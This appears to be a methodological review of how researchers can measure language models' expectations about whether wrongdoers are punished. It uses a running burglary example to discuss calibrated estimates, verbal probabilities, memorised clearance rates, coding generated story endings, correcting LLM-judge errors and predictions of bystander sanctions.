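To give a range, a model has to estimate how wrong it could be, and models have done this badly. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked several small commercial models for ranges on estimation questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Ranges that should have contained the true answer 99% of the time contained it about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's 99% ranges contained it 64% of the time, and its 90% ranges 63% of the time. Ranges built from its token probabilities did better, at 90% and 85%. These results come from 2024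 and 2025 models answering questions about powers of ten, so they may not carry over to the burglary question, but a range like "7 to 23" should still be checked against known rates before anyone relies on its width.

A researcher can also ask for a distribution over what happens to the man, which is different from a range for the arrest rate. The researcher lists outcomes, such as arrest, informal sanctions only and no sanction, and asks the model for probabilities that add up to 100%. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) always includes "None of the above" in its prompt, which would let the model assign probability to outcomes that the researcher forgot.

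In *BehaviorBench* (2026), which compares models with data on human behaviour, most general-purpose models came closer to the human distribution when they stated it than when the benchmark built it from repeated individual answers. Models trained to imitate human behaviour tended to do better with repeated answers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that asking models to state a distribution improved calibration on several sets of questions but made it worse for a small model on hard mathematics.

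Different models can also state very different distributions. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had models spread a traveller's preferences over 300 airports. Switching between sizes of Llama changed the result more than changing the prompt did. A figure of 14 in 100 should therefore come with the model's exact name.

Weighted candidates require the most work from the model, which has to produce several estimates and judge each one. In one of Jhang's examples, GPT-6.1 Sol read about Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and estimated the chance that he both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It gave 2% when asked for one number. When asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, for a weighted average of 1.925%.

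Asking for weights can make answers worse. In a later experiment, Jhang found that it raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points compared with asking for candidates alone. Once the model had written its candidates and weights, using the weights instead of a plain average changed the errors by less than 0.1 points. So the harm came from the request for weights, which changed the candidates themselves. The five candidates also aren't independent opinions, since they all come from one reply. For the burglary, asking for one number in many separate calls seems safer.

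### When the answer is a word

Chat models often express probabilities in words, so it is useful to know what they mean by "unlikely". In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions describes, from "impossible" to "certain". They asked each model ten times and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

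The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Between those points, models gave higher numbers than people. The biggest difference was for "possible", at about 51 for models and 37 for people. Weak evidence suggested that the difference is larger for negative expressions such as "unlikely" than for positive ones. A researcher who converts a model's "unlikely" using a table of human averages will therefore tend to get too low a number. A user who reads that the burglar is "unlikely" to be caught may think capture is less likely than the model's own number would imply.

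Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word that describes it, and in a separate call asked for the number that the word represents. GPT-5.5's answers were 4.5 points from the starting number on average. Four models, including Llama 3 8B (27.7) and GPT-5.4 nano (26.8), had larger average errors than the 25 points expected from answering 50 every time. Even GPT-5.5 returned only 15 different numbers. An error of 4.5 points is small on a scale of 100, but it is about a third of the burglar's 14.

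Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent, but it led a few to give nonsensical answers. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave "impossible" a probability of 50%, and GPT-OSS 20B once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it estimated how often such an oddly punctuated prompt would occur.

These words were presented on their own. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it was attached to a statement the models believed. The number for "an arrest is unlikely" may therefore reflect both the meaning of "unlikely" and the model's own view of how likely an arrest for burglary is.

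### When the prompt contains the odds

Another way to get a number is to ask whether the police will arrest the man, yes or no, and read the probability the model gives to "yes". Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues give good reasons to distrust the result in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024). They tested 12 models on problems where the text determines the correct probabilities. If someone draws a marble at random from a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red, the next word should be "red" with probability 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

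The first of three problem sets had 165,000 marble problems, made by combining 5 sentence templates, 300 pairs of numbers and 110 ordered pairs of colours. The second had 33,600 short stories with the same numbers, such as lightning striking a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars. In the third, the model had to draw a number uniformly from a short interval. Chat models were prompted to match their probabilities to the numbers, but on the first two sets every one of them did worse than a rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous option, mostly because they put too much probability on one answer.

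Changing details that should be irrelevant also changed the answers. GPT-4o-mini tended to choose the colour with more marbles when white was the first of the two colours, but when white was second it tended to choose the non-white colour whatever the numbers were. How often the numbers appear in text also mattered, though not in a consistent direction. On the marble problems, a larger gap in frequency between the two numbers went with worse calibration in base models and better calibration in the GPT chat models.

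These models are now old, but the results fit with those of Jang and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 split but not produce one. A model could read that police make an arrest in 14 of every 100 burglaries, give "yes" a probability of 1%, and still state 14% when asked for a percentage. Researchers who use the probability of "yes" should at least ask the question with the options in both orders.

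### Estimating figures that nobody has published

To judge whether 14 in 100 is a good estimate, we need a true value that the model hasn't memorised. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) produces many such values by calculating averages for randomly chosen subgroups in three datasets, which cover US job advertisements, company finance and the health of American adults. One example is the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above some level. The overall averages may well be in a model's training text, but few people will have written about that subgroup.

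A program defined each subgroup by randomly choosing up to three conditions from values that occur in the data. It discarded a subgroup if it contained too few people or companies, or if its average was within 5% of the overall average, since a model could then come close by giving the well-known overall figure. This left 178 statistics: 43 on pay, 61 on finance and 74 on health. Of these, 19 were overall averages and 159 were for subgroups.

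Models had to give a probability distribution for the true average by choosing a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and supplying its parameters. The prompt stressed that the distribution should express uncertainty about the average, not the variation between individuals. Renda and colleagues also tried asking for five percentiles, or for a mean and standard deviation. Changing the form of the request, the system prompt, or the settings for randomness and reasoning effort made no important difference.

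The beta distribution is the natural choice for the burglary because it covers proportions between 0 and 1. A beta distribution with parameters 7 and 43 has a mean of 7/(7 + 43), or 14%, and a standard deviation of about 5 points. Someone who started by treating every arrest rate as equally likely, and then saw 6 arrests in 48 burglaries, would end up with this distribution. If a model gives this distribution as its answer, its stated uncertainty is therefore about what 48 observed cases would justify.

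Renda and colleagues measured knowledge in similar terms, by comparing the models with estimates from small random samples of the real data. These are the percentages of statistics on which OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than the sample was:

| Size of sample | Pay | Company finance | Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 37% | 51% | 74% |
| 10 | 22% | 51% | 60% |
| 20 | 13% | 49% | 47% |
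| 30 | 9% | 51% | 38% |

Overall, they judged a model's estimate to be worth about five real cases. Most of the models had an average error no lower than that of the five-case samples, and some had a significantly higher one. The estimates were still useful when combined with data. Starting from o4-mini's distribution and adding five real cases beat using the five cases alone about 70% of the time in all three areas.

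The models also tended to overestimate, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy except on health. Some answers may have been in the training text despite the precautions. None of the statistics were about crime, and newer models may do better. But if the result also held for crime, a model's estimate for an unusual kind of burglary would be much less informative than those 48 cases suggest. Five cases are a weak guide to a rare outcome. If 14% of burglaries end in arrest, there is a 47% chance that none of the five would.

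### Recalling a clearance rate

Police forces publish how many ordinary burglaries they clear, and journalists repeat the figures, so a model that answers 14 may be repeating one of them. Its answer would then show that it has learned a statistic, but not that it assumes a similar rate when it writes a story, plays a citizen in a simulation or advises someone whose laptop is missing.

Models can recite figures of this kind. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that GPT-4o could give past US unemployment rates to within a tenth of a percentage point. Telling it not to use what it knew didn't help. When they asked it to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether economic growth would exceed 2.5%, it was right 97.6% of the time before that date and 98.0% after it, but 40% of the time for quarters beyond its training data. They also prove that, once a model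 has seen the answers, its outputs alone can't show whether it has any skill at forecasting. Adding "Please don't rely on published statistics" to the burglary question is therefore not useful.

Waiting for new figures is the cleanest solution for economic forecasts, but it is less helpful for crime. Clearance rates usually change slowly, so a model can do well on next year's figure by repeating last year's.

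A better approach is to ask about combinations of offence, place and circumstance for which nobody has published a figure. The man could force the door of a houseboat in a town of 8,000 people, then offer the laptop to the owner's cousin. Where police release records of individual incidents, the researcher can copy the OpenEstimate procedure and calculate true rates for random combinations of recorded details. Where they don't, the researcher can still check whether the answers change sensibly from one version of the question to the next:

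| Question | Reciting one figure | Estimating each case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the police arrest him? | 14 | 14 |
| Does a court convict him? | 14 | 7 |
| Do they arrest him if a camera filmed his face? | 14 | 35 |
| Do they arrest him if he wore a mask and gloves? | 14 | 8 |
| Do his friends turn on him? | 14 | 30 |

Each question should go in a separate conversation, so that the model can't just adjust its previous answer. Most models will probably start from a remembered figure and move it up or down, as a well-informed person would, and few will produce the middle column exactly. The differences between a model's answers are then better evidence of its expectations than its first answer is.

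The researcher can also test recall directly. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) asks a model a separate, rough question about what happened, then checks whether its forecasts predict better where it is more likely to recall the outcome. For crime, the researcher would ask the model for the published clearance rate of each offence and check whether its estimates are accurate only where it recalls that rate correctly. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) uses a model's errors about past events to predict where its forecasts will go wrong. Similarly, a model that wrongly recalls the clearance rate for burglary as 30% could carry that error into every variation on the burglary. The researcher can also use wrongs that have no official rate, such as taking a colleague's lunch from the office fridge.

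A model that recites official figures may also be a poor stand-in for people, whose beliefs about punishment seem to bear little relation to actual levels. Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005), in *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, interviewed 1,500 residents of 54 large urban US counties about punishment for homicide, robbery, assault and burglary. Of their 20 estimates of how actual punishment levels affected residents' beliefs, two were positive and significant, one was negative and significant, and 17 were not significantly different from zero.

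### What "punished" means in the question

Kleck and colleagues asked separately about the certainty, severity and swiftness of punishment, and their interviewers explained each offence in plain language. Questions to a model need the same care. If a question uses only the word "punished", one answer may be about arrest and the next about how the offender's friends would react, and the ambiguity would then cause some of the spread in the answers. A model might also give a memorized clearance rate, which doesn't cover the friends' reaction.

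The chance of arrest also depends on how many burglaries the question covers. If each one has an independent 14% chance of leading to arrest, a man who commits ten has a 78% chance of being arrested at least once (1 − 0.86¹⁰). "Will he get caught?" could reasonably refer to one burglary or to all ten. Burglaries that the owner never reports rarely lead to an arrest, so including them lowers the rate. A clearer question would be "Out of 100 burglaries like this one that the owner reports to the police, how many lead to an arrest within a year?"

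## Coding the endings of generated stories

In story completion, the researcher counts the endings in which someone punishes the man for the theft, without asking the model about punishment. This can reveal sanctions that a question about arrest would miss, such as a brother who stops answering the man's calls. It is difficult to decide how to code each ending, and whether endings in fiction are evidence of expectations at all.

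### Choosing openings and sampling stories

A good opening contains a wrong and stops before anything reveals the outcome. *The Disappearance of Moral Choice in Serially Reproduced Narratives* (Breithaupt, Gardner and colleagues, 2013) includes one written for an experiment with people. Jessica, a cashier at a university food court, sees her friend Susan, who is short of money, hide an apple in her bag. Susan comes to the till without mentioning the apple, and the text stops as Jessica begins to ring up the food. In a pretest, 74 readers rated how important it was to punish or at least confront the wrongdoer. The average was 3.67 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the story didn't push readers strongly either way.

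The opening of the burglary story could end when the man puts the laptop in his rucksack and shuts the back door behind him. It shouldn't mention a camera, a siren or a neighbour at the window, because details like these tend to matter later in a story.

A test needs more than one opening, because the opening determines so much of what follows. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) had five models write a story from each of 10,272 prompts, and had one of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, label every story on 304 narrative features, such as how the plot resolves. Sedaghat Payam (2026) reanalysed 213 of these features in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*. Stories that two models wrote from the same prompt differed 41% less, on average, than those they wrote from different prompts on similar subjects. For the 690 prompts that had a very similar counterpart,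 the reduction was 25%.

Sampling 10 completions of each of 20 burglary openings is therefore better than sampling 200 completions of one. The 200 stories are still not 200 independent observations. If the outcomes of stories with the same opening have a correlation of 0.3, the sample contains as much information as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 54, independent stories. Resampling whole openings when calculating a confidence interval, as Sedaghat Payam did with prompts, accounts for this correlation.

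Models also repeat themselves. For *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) had ten models write two stories for each of 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, and collected two human stories per prompt. An automatic method chose which of two stories was closer to a reference story in themes, actions and outcomes. When one of the two came from the same model as the reference, the method chose it 80 to 90% of the time for most of the larger models. When the reference and one candidate were both by people, it chose the human candidate only 31% of the time.

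Thennal D K and Hatzel found that changing the sampling temperature (the setting for randomness) did little to make the stories more varied. They measured similarity, not punishment, but their result suggests that 200 endings could all be versions of the same plot. They also left out a small base model because it couldn't write coherent stories of the right length, so the method may be hard to use on such models.

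Length also matters, because a shorter story has less room for an arrest. The StoryScope prompts specified about 6,200 words on average, but GPT-5.4 wrote 6,651 and Gemini 3 Flash only 3,155. Researchers should set a length that the models can keep to and separately record any story cut off by the output limit. They should also count refusals separately. The StoryScope models refused only 24 stories, but they might refuse more often if every opening contained a crime.

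### Four codes and some awkward endings

Four outcome codes are enough for most purposes:

| Code | Rule | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formally punished | Someone with official power arrests, charges or penalises him for the theft | A constable arrests him outside a pawnshop |
| Informally punished | Someone else imposes a cost on him because of the theft | His sister finds the laptop and throws him out |
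| Escaped | The story makes clear that nobody will | Ten years pass and nobody ever asks |
| Unresolved | The story ends without settling the matter | A car slows down outside his flat |

If the police arrest the wrongdoer and his sister throws him out, the labeller should record both, so that the researcher can report arrests alone as well as sanctions of any kind. If he falls off the garden wall and breaks his leg, the injury doesn't count as a sanction because nobody imposed it on him, though the reader may feel that he deserved it.

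Endings that involve remorse are harder to code. Suppose the man returns the laptop with a note and never hears about it again. Under the definition of a sanction he has escaped, since nobody penalized him, but many labellers will be reluctant to say so. Such endings could be common, because 47% of the StoryScope models' stories resolved their main events through inner understanding or acceptance, compared with 27% of the human stories. A "made amends" label, used alongside the four codes, would show how many of the escapes are of this kind.

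Labellers also need a rule for what counts as evidence. When Breithaupt and colleagues coded what people wrote about Jessica and Susan, they marked the ending as undecided unless the text contained a clear marker of a decision, such as "Jessica lets it go". Each code is easier to check if the labeller copies out the sentence that settles it.

### Blind labelling and agreement

Labellers shouldn't know who wrote a story or what result the researcher hopes for. Removing the author's name only partly hides who wrote it. A classifier that Russell and colleagues trained on the raw text distinguished human stories from machine stories almost perfectly, and a person who reads dozens of them may start to notice the difference. To hide the style, a model could first reduce each story to a plain outline, but it might make an ambiguous ending seem clear.

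Two labellers should code at least some of the same stories. Raw agreement is misleading when one code is very common, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labellers agree on 170 of 200 stories (0.85), and each codes 55% as punished, 15% as escaped and 30% as unresolved. Chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.15² + 0.30², or 0.415, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.415) / 0.585, or 0.74.

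A model can do the labelling if people check it. For StoryScope, two people and Gemini 3 Flash labelled the same 240 items from 12 stories. Kappa was 0.91 between the model and one person, 0.77 between the model and the other, and 0.74 between the two people. The agreement is encouraging, but 12 stories is a small test, and none of the labelled features was punishment. The model's labels also barely changed over five runs, but this is weaker evidence because a model can repeat the same mistake.

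Keeping only the labels that the model gives with high confidence can improve agreement with people, but it would also remove the ambiguous stories, many of which belong under "unresolved". Thennal D K and Hatzel found that GPT-5's judgments of similarity matched people's 81% of the time overall and 92.8% at maximum reported confidence, so they used only the maximum-confidence judgments for some comparisons.

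### What to do with unresolved endings

Suppose that 110 of 200 completions end in punishment of either kind, 30 in escape and 60 unresolved. (These figures, like all the burglary figures below, are invented.) The share that end in punishment depends on what the researcher does with the 60:

| Treatment of the unresolved stories | Working | Punished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 110 / 140 | 79% |
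| Count them all as escapes | 110 / 200 | 55% |
| Count them all as punished | 170 / 200 | 85% |

Sampling error adds further uncertainty. If the stories are independent, the 79% has a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 85%. Allowing for sampling error at both ends widens the range of 55% to 85% to about 48% to 90%. More stories would narrow the confidence interval but would not reduce the 30-point gap between the two extreme treatments.

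The 79% describes all the stories only if the unresolved ones would have split in the same proportion as the rest, which is doubtful. A writer who has decided on an arrest will usually show it, but a story in which the man gets away with it can just end, because escape is mostly the absence of an event. If the unresolved stories therefore include a larger share of escapes than the resolved ones, 79% is too high for the full set.

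To find out, researchers can have the model continue the 60 open stories for another page. Suppose that 20 then end in punishment, 20 end in escape, and 20 remain open. The totals become 130, 50 and 20, so the share of punishment among resolved stories falls to 72%, and the possible range for all stories narrows to between 65% and 75%. However, asking for another page implies that something else should happen, which may make an arrest more likely.

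Reporting a single figure can be defensible if its purpose is clear. The 55% figure is the right one for describing what readers of machine-written fiction will see, since only those stories show a punishment. For comparison with the relative probability of two endings, 79% is better because both measures leave out unresolved stories. In either case, the paper should publish all three counts.

### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

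A labeller who sometimes confuses punishment with escape will get the share wrong even with millions of stories. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. It needs the labeller's sensitivity (the share of punished endings that it codes as punished) and specificity (the share of escapes that it codes as escapes):

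true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, the 79% becomes

(0.786 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.686 / 0.85 = 81%

About 113 of the 140 resolved endings were really punishments and 27 were escapes. The labeller missed about 6 of the punishments and coded about 3 of the escapes as punishments, which gives the 110 punishments it reported.

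The correction is small here because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. With these error rates, they cancel exactly when the true share is two thirds. The raw figure is too high when the true share is below that and too low when it is above, so raw figures make sources look more alike than they are. If another writer punished the burglar in 40% of resolved stories, the raw figure would be 44%, and the gap between that writer and the model would appear to be 35 points instead of 41.

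The error rates themselves come from a set of stories that people have labelled, so they are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues combine the sources of uncertainty in one formula. Let *p* be the labelled share among *n* stories, *θ* the corrected share, *q*₁ the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ punished stories, and *q*₀ the specificity measured on *m*₀ escapes. The variance of the corrected share is then

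[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

If people have checked 40 punished stories and 40 escapes, the standard error is 5.3 percentage points and the 95% interval is about 70% to 91%. Lee and colleagues' own interval, which adds an adjustment for small samples, is 70% to 94%. Treating the error rates as exactly known would give 73% to 89%. Because most of the stories end in punishment, uncertainty about the sensitivity matters about nine times as much here as uncertainty about the specificity, so any extra checking should go mainly to punished stories.

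This calculation assumes that the labeller identifies unresolved endings perfectly. If it doesn't, the researcher needs its error rates for all three outcomes and has to solve three equations together. Suppose it also codes 15% of truly unresolved stories as punished and 5% as escapes, but never codes a resolved story as unresolved. The 60 stories it coded as unresolved are then 80% of the true total of 75. Correcting the other two counts gives about 101 stories that ended in punishment and 24 that ended in escape. The share punished among resolved stories is still 81%, but the range for all stories widens from 55–85% to 51–88%.

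*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why a labeller's error rates need to be checked separately for every source of stories. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for a useless one. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, this measure was 0.38 for one small model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models could make the better one look clearly worse.

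The same could happen with endings. Suppose people also finish the burglary story, and they tend to imply an arrest where the model describes one, so the labeller's sensitivity is only 80% on their stories. If people punish the man in 85% of resolved endings, the labeller will report punishment in 69.5%. Correcting that figure with the error rates for the model's stories gives 70%, well below the model's 81%, even though people punish him slightly more often. Correcting it with the error rates for people's stories gives 85%.

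### Why a story isn't a forecast

Even if every ending is coded correctly, the 81% doesn't measure how likely the model thinks a real burglar is to be punished. When a story opens with a man stealing a laptop, readers expect something to come of the theft, so a novelist can send him to prison even while knowing that most burglars get away with it.

The expected ending depends on genre. *Homicide in Television Drama Series*, a chapter on murder in television fiction, calls all such drama formulaic and notes that most of it resolves the crime, even when the setting is gritty. It cites the literary theorist Todorov, who described the whodunit as two stories, one of the crime and one of the investigation. The chapter also gives a reason to code punishment separately from detection. In *Law and Order: SVU*, the audience always learns who did it, but justice doesn't always follow. In series that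 follow the criminal, such as *Dexter*, the plot depends on the killer staying free for the next episode.

A model that has learned these conventions will write an arrest when the opening reads like a detective story and an escape when it reads like a heist. Both endings can be accurate predictions of how such stories go. A fair comparison therefore needs endings that people write for the same openings, under the same instructions and at the same length, with the same labellers coding both sets blind. If the burglar is punished in 81% of the model's resolved endings, a human rate of 80% would mean the model is matching ordinary fiction, while a human rate of 50% would mean it has a tendency toward punishment that the conventions of fiction don't explain.

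Unresolved stories can distort this comparison too. Suppose that of 200 human stories, 70 end in punishment, 20 end in escape and 110 are unresolved. Punishment then appears in 35% of all the human stories, against 55% of the model's. Among resolved stories the figures are 78% and 79%, so the gap in this example comes from the model leaving fewer stories unresolved, not from a greater tendency to punish.

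Existing collections of matched stories don't fully provide this control. For StoryScope, Gemini 2.5 Flash read finished human stories and wrote a prompt to fit each one, and the models then wrote stories from those prompts. The human writers never saw the prompts, so Sedaghat Payam left their stories out of the reanalysis. A prompt based on a finished story may also contain hints about how it ends. The Reddit stories are better in this respect because people wrote them in response to the prompts. However, Thennal D K and Hatzel kept only stories with at least 100 upvotes, and readers may vote for satisfying endings.

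### How often wrongs go unpunished in human stories

Studies of television suggest that whether a story punishes wrongdoing depends heavily on who does it. *Clearing Crime in Prime-Time* (Rhineberger-Dunn, Briggs and Rader, 2016) examines four crime dramas, in which police clear offences at much higher rates than the national averages.

Television crime dramas mostly depict violent crime. Soulliere (2003), in *Prime-Time Crime*, counted 113 crimes in 63 episodes of three dramas from the 1999/2000 season, of which 80% were violent crimes and 7% were property crimes. A high clearance rate on television therefore applies mainly to murder and assault, and there may be few fictional burglaries to compare with those in our generated stories.

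Police officers who break the rules in the same kind of programme are almost never punished. Color of Change's *Normalizing Injustice* (2020) covers 353 episodes of 26 crime series from the 2017–18 season. Police, prosecutors and other justice professionals committed 453 wrongful acts in them, and the shows depicted investigations of 13. That is 2.9% of the acts. The report gives 3.7% because it divides 13 by the number of episodes. Six characters faced criminal charges, four were suspended and one was found guilty. In 18 of the series, "good guy" characters who did wrong outnumbered "bad guy" ones by an average of eight to one.

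Education Week (1998) reported that researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had analyzed violence in American entertainment television and concluded that most of it goes unpunished. Their analysis went beyond crime drama to include comedies, films and cartoons, where much of the violence may come from heroes or serve as a joke. The unit of counting can also affect the result. A villain who hits someone in the second scene and goes to prison in the last counts as punished only if coders judge the whole story rather than each scene separately.

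These results suggest that a single "punishment rate in fiction" is meaningless. They also point to a problem with the burglary opening, which follows the man through the back door, making him the main character. A model may treat him as it would treat a hero who bends the rules. Writing some openings from the owner's point of view would show how much this matters.

Retelling experiments by Breithaupt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes remove the chance of punishment from a story. Participants read and retold the story of Susan's apple. When one of the two women narrated it, 23 of 30 retellings (77%) kept the open ending. When the story was in the third person, only 40% did, and in just over half Jessica let the theft pass. Whenever retellers invented a decision for her, she decided to do nothing.

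In a second story, a man called Max is on his way to a job interview when he sees two children take an old man's umbrella and throw it into a bush. The story was passed from one person to the next for up to five retellings, and in 10 of 26 cases Max's choice about whether to step in had disappeared. In one version he walks on, wondering what kind of city he has come to. In a variant where the children kept the umbrella, 12 of 14 retellings still included Max's chance to step in, but these were first retellings, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

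These were all small pilot samples, and retellers try to reproduce a story, not finish it. Breithaupt and colleagues suggest that retellers may prefer that nobody intervenes, or may find the choice uncomfortable. Either would make punishment less likely for minor wrongs, whereas crime drama would make it more likely for serious ones. The difference between first and third person is also a good reason to keep the narrator the same when comparing models with people.

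### What models put in their stories

No study of model-written fiction seems to have counted how often wrongdoers are punished. The closest evidence is about how plots resolve and how characters come across. These are the StoryScope results that bear most directly on endings, with the five models averaged:

| Feature | Human stories | Model stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The main events resolve through inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
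| The protagonist's choice drives the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| The narrator comments explicitly on the themes | 52% | 77% |
| The story presents the protagonist's choices as morally mixed | 59% | 38% |
| How openly the story states its themes or morals (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 3.94 |

Russell and colleagues measured resolution and moralising but did not measure punishment. They found that models' stories moralise more and leave less in doubt than human ones, which does not show that models punish wrongdoers more often. A story can make its moral plain by having the burglar realise he was wrong and return the laptop. The top two rows of the table are at least as good evidence for this kind of ending as for an arrest, so the models' punishment rate could be above or below the human one.

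Individual models also differ in ways that could affect informal sanctions. Gossip and rumour played a salient part in the plot of 64% of GPT-5.4's stories, compared with 44 to 55% for the other sources. Gossip about a wrongdoer is a sanction, but the feature covers gossip about anything, so this is only a hint that a burglar in a GPT-5.4 story might be more likely to face informal sanctions from his neighbours.

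*The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* is an older comparison of tone. Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024) collected 272,600 human stories from Reddit and had GPT-3.5 write 206,226 stories for 97,219 of the same prompts. They scored the words attached to each protagonist on six scales. On average, GPT-3.5's words were more positive and suggested more control but less activity, and fewer of them concerned appearance or intellect. The scores don't cover what happens to the protagonist, though a burglar described as pleasant and in control may be more likely to get away with it. GPT-3.5 was also told to write something that Reddit users would like and upvote, which could by itself have made its stories more cheerful.

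The strongest sign that a model might avoid punishment in its stories comes from *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025). Rettberg and Wigers had gpt-4o-mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries, and specified only a 1,500-word "potential" story from that country. Most followed one plot, in which someone who lives in or returns to a small town solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition or organising a community event. The stories toned down real conflicts and favoured nostalgia and reconciliation.

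Rettberg and Wigers studied plot rather than punishment, and they had no matched human stories. Their prompt also included no crime, so the model could write a story without one. An opening in which the man already has the laptop prevents that. The model could still end the story with the owner forgiving him at the village festival, and a labeller would have to code that as an escape.

Some of the missing evidence would be easy to produce. Russell and colleagues have released all 51,336 machine-written stories, so a researcher could select those that involve wrongdoing and code what happens to the wrongdoer. They couldn't release the human stories because of copyright, so a comparison with people would need separate copies of the originals or, better, new endings written for the purpose.

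## Predicting how bystanders and offenders behave

A burglar's friends and neighbours can punish him even if the police never find him. To learn whether a model expects this, a researcher can describe the wrongdoing and ask what onlookers would do. Models are good at recognising a sanction that a story already describes. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) gave GPT-4o short stories about littering or pushing into a queue and asked questions such as whether anyone scolded the offender. GPT-4o was over 96% accurate. Predicting a sanction that the story doesn't mention is harder. The most direct evidence on this comes from NormReact, Rai and colleagues' dataset of 450 everyday norm violations.

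### What people expected of onlookers

Rai and colleagues took about 90 situations for each of five areas of morality from an older collection, keeping only acts that the collection's rules of thumb condemned. For example, James wears his friend's and brother's underwear. They recruited 871 raters online, and each judged three situations, so each situation got about six ratings. Raters chose from eight reactions, five of them sanctions, for three kinds of onlooker: close ties (family and close friends), weak ties (such as coworkers and acquaintances) and strangers. The study covers only American norms.

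| Expected reaction | Close ties | Weak ties | Strangers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 22% | 38% | 60% |
| Confront the person, verbally or physically | 35% | 12.5% | 8% |

Anger, contempt and disgust made up 65% of the emotions raters expected from strangers and 47% of those they expected from people close to the offender, so raters didn't think that strangers would care less. Rai and colleagues explain that strangers don't act because they lack the standing to do so. A brother is entitled to tell James off, but a stranger who did so would also be breaking a norm.

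Raters may have expected no reaction in some of the situations because they saw nothing to react to. They found only 78% of the situations socially inappropriate and 73% morally wrong. This explanation would be less likely to apply to the burglary, which is more clearly wrong.

### How the models differed

Rai and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, and to three smaller models with public weights: GPT-OSS 20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B. They didn't tell the models to answer as any particular kind of person. The models predicted too much gossip and verbal confrontation, although the three commercial models and GPT-OSS shifted towards predicting inaction when the onlooker was a stranger. When asked what onlookers should do, the models switched from gossip to confrontation, whereas people preferred restraint in both cases.

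Rai and colleagues write that the open models over-predicted gossip by "up to 66%" for weak ties, but they don't say whether they mean percentage points or a relative increase. If people expected gossip 30% of the time (an invented figure), a model would be at 96% under the first reading and 50% under the second. Both fit their remark that the models turned gossip from a moderate response into the dominant one, though the first is possible only if people's own figure was 34% or less. The excess was large under either reading, but someone would have to recalculate it from the released data to establish its size.

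The models also predicted different emotions in onlookers than people did. People expected shame and guilt to make up about 19% of the emotions of those close to the offender, since a brother's behaviour can reflect on the family. The models predicted 4 to 11% for this group and close to zero for everyone else. This could affect predictions about the burglary, because a sister who feels ashamed might quietly return the laptop, while one who feels only contempt is more likely to throw her brother out.

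A model might predict more sanctions only because it rates the act as worse. The open models did rate the situations as more wrong than people did, whereas Claude rated them as less wrong and the other two commercial models were close to people. But Rai and colleagues compared the chance of a sanction at each strength of emotion. Several models predicted a sanction almost every time once the emotion was moderately strong, while people's predictions rose more gradually. The pattern was the same for perceived wrongness. This is their best evidence that the models predict sanctions more readily than people do, because it compares reactions to acts that provoke similar disapproval. Some of the difference in steepness could still be noise, since individual people use rating scales inconsistently, which flattens the human curve.

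The models' answers also varied less than people's, which tends to exaggerate whichever reaction is most common. This can't explain the whole result, because Rai and colleagues describe doing nothing as the most common reaction in most contexts. A model that always chose the most common reaction would therefore usually be more lenient than people.

### What the classification scores can show

Rai and colleagues also reduced the eight reactions to two, sanction or no sanction, and scored the models against the raters' majority view. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of predicted sanctions that were right) with recall (the share of real sanctions that the model predicted). When predicting what onlookers would do, models averaged about 0.8 for close ties, 0.7 for weak ties and 0.48 for strangers. Elsewhere in the paper, they report averages of 0.69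 for close ties and 0.56 for weak ties, and they don't explain the difference.

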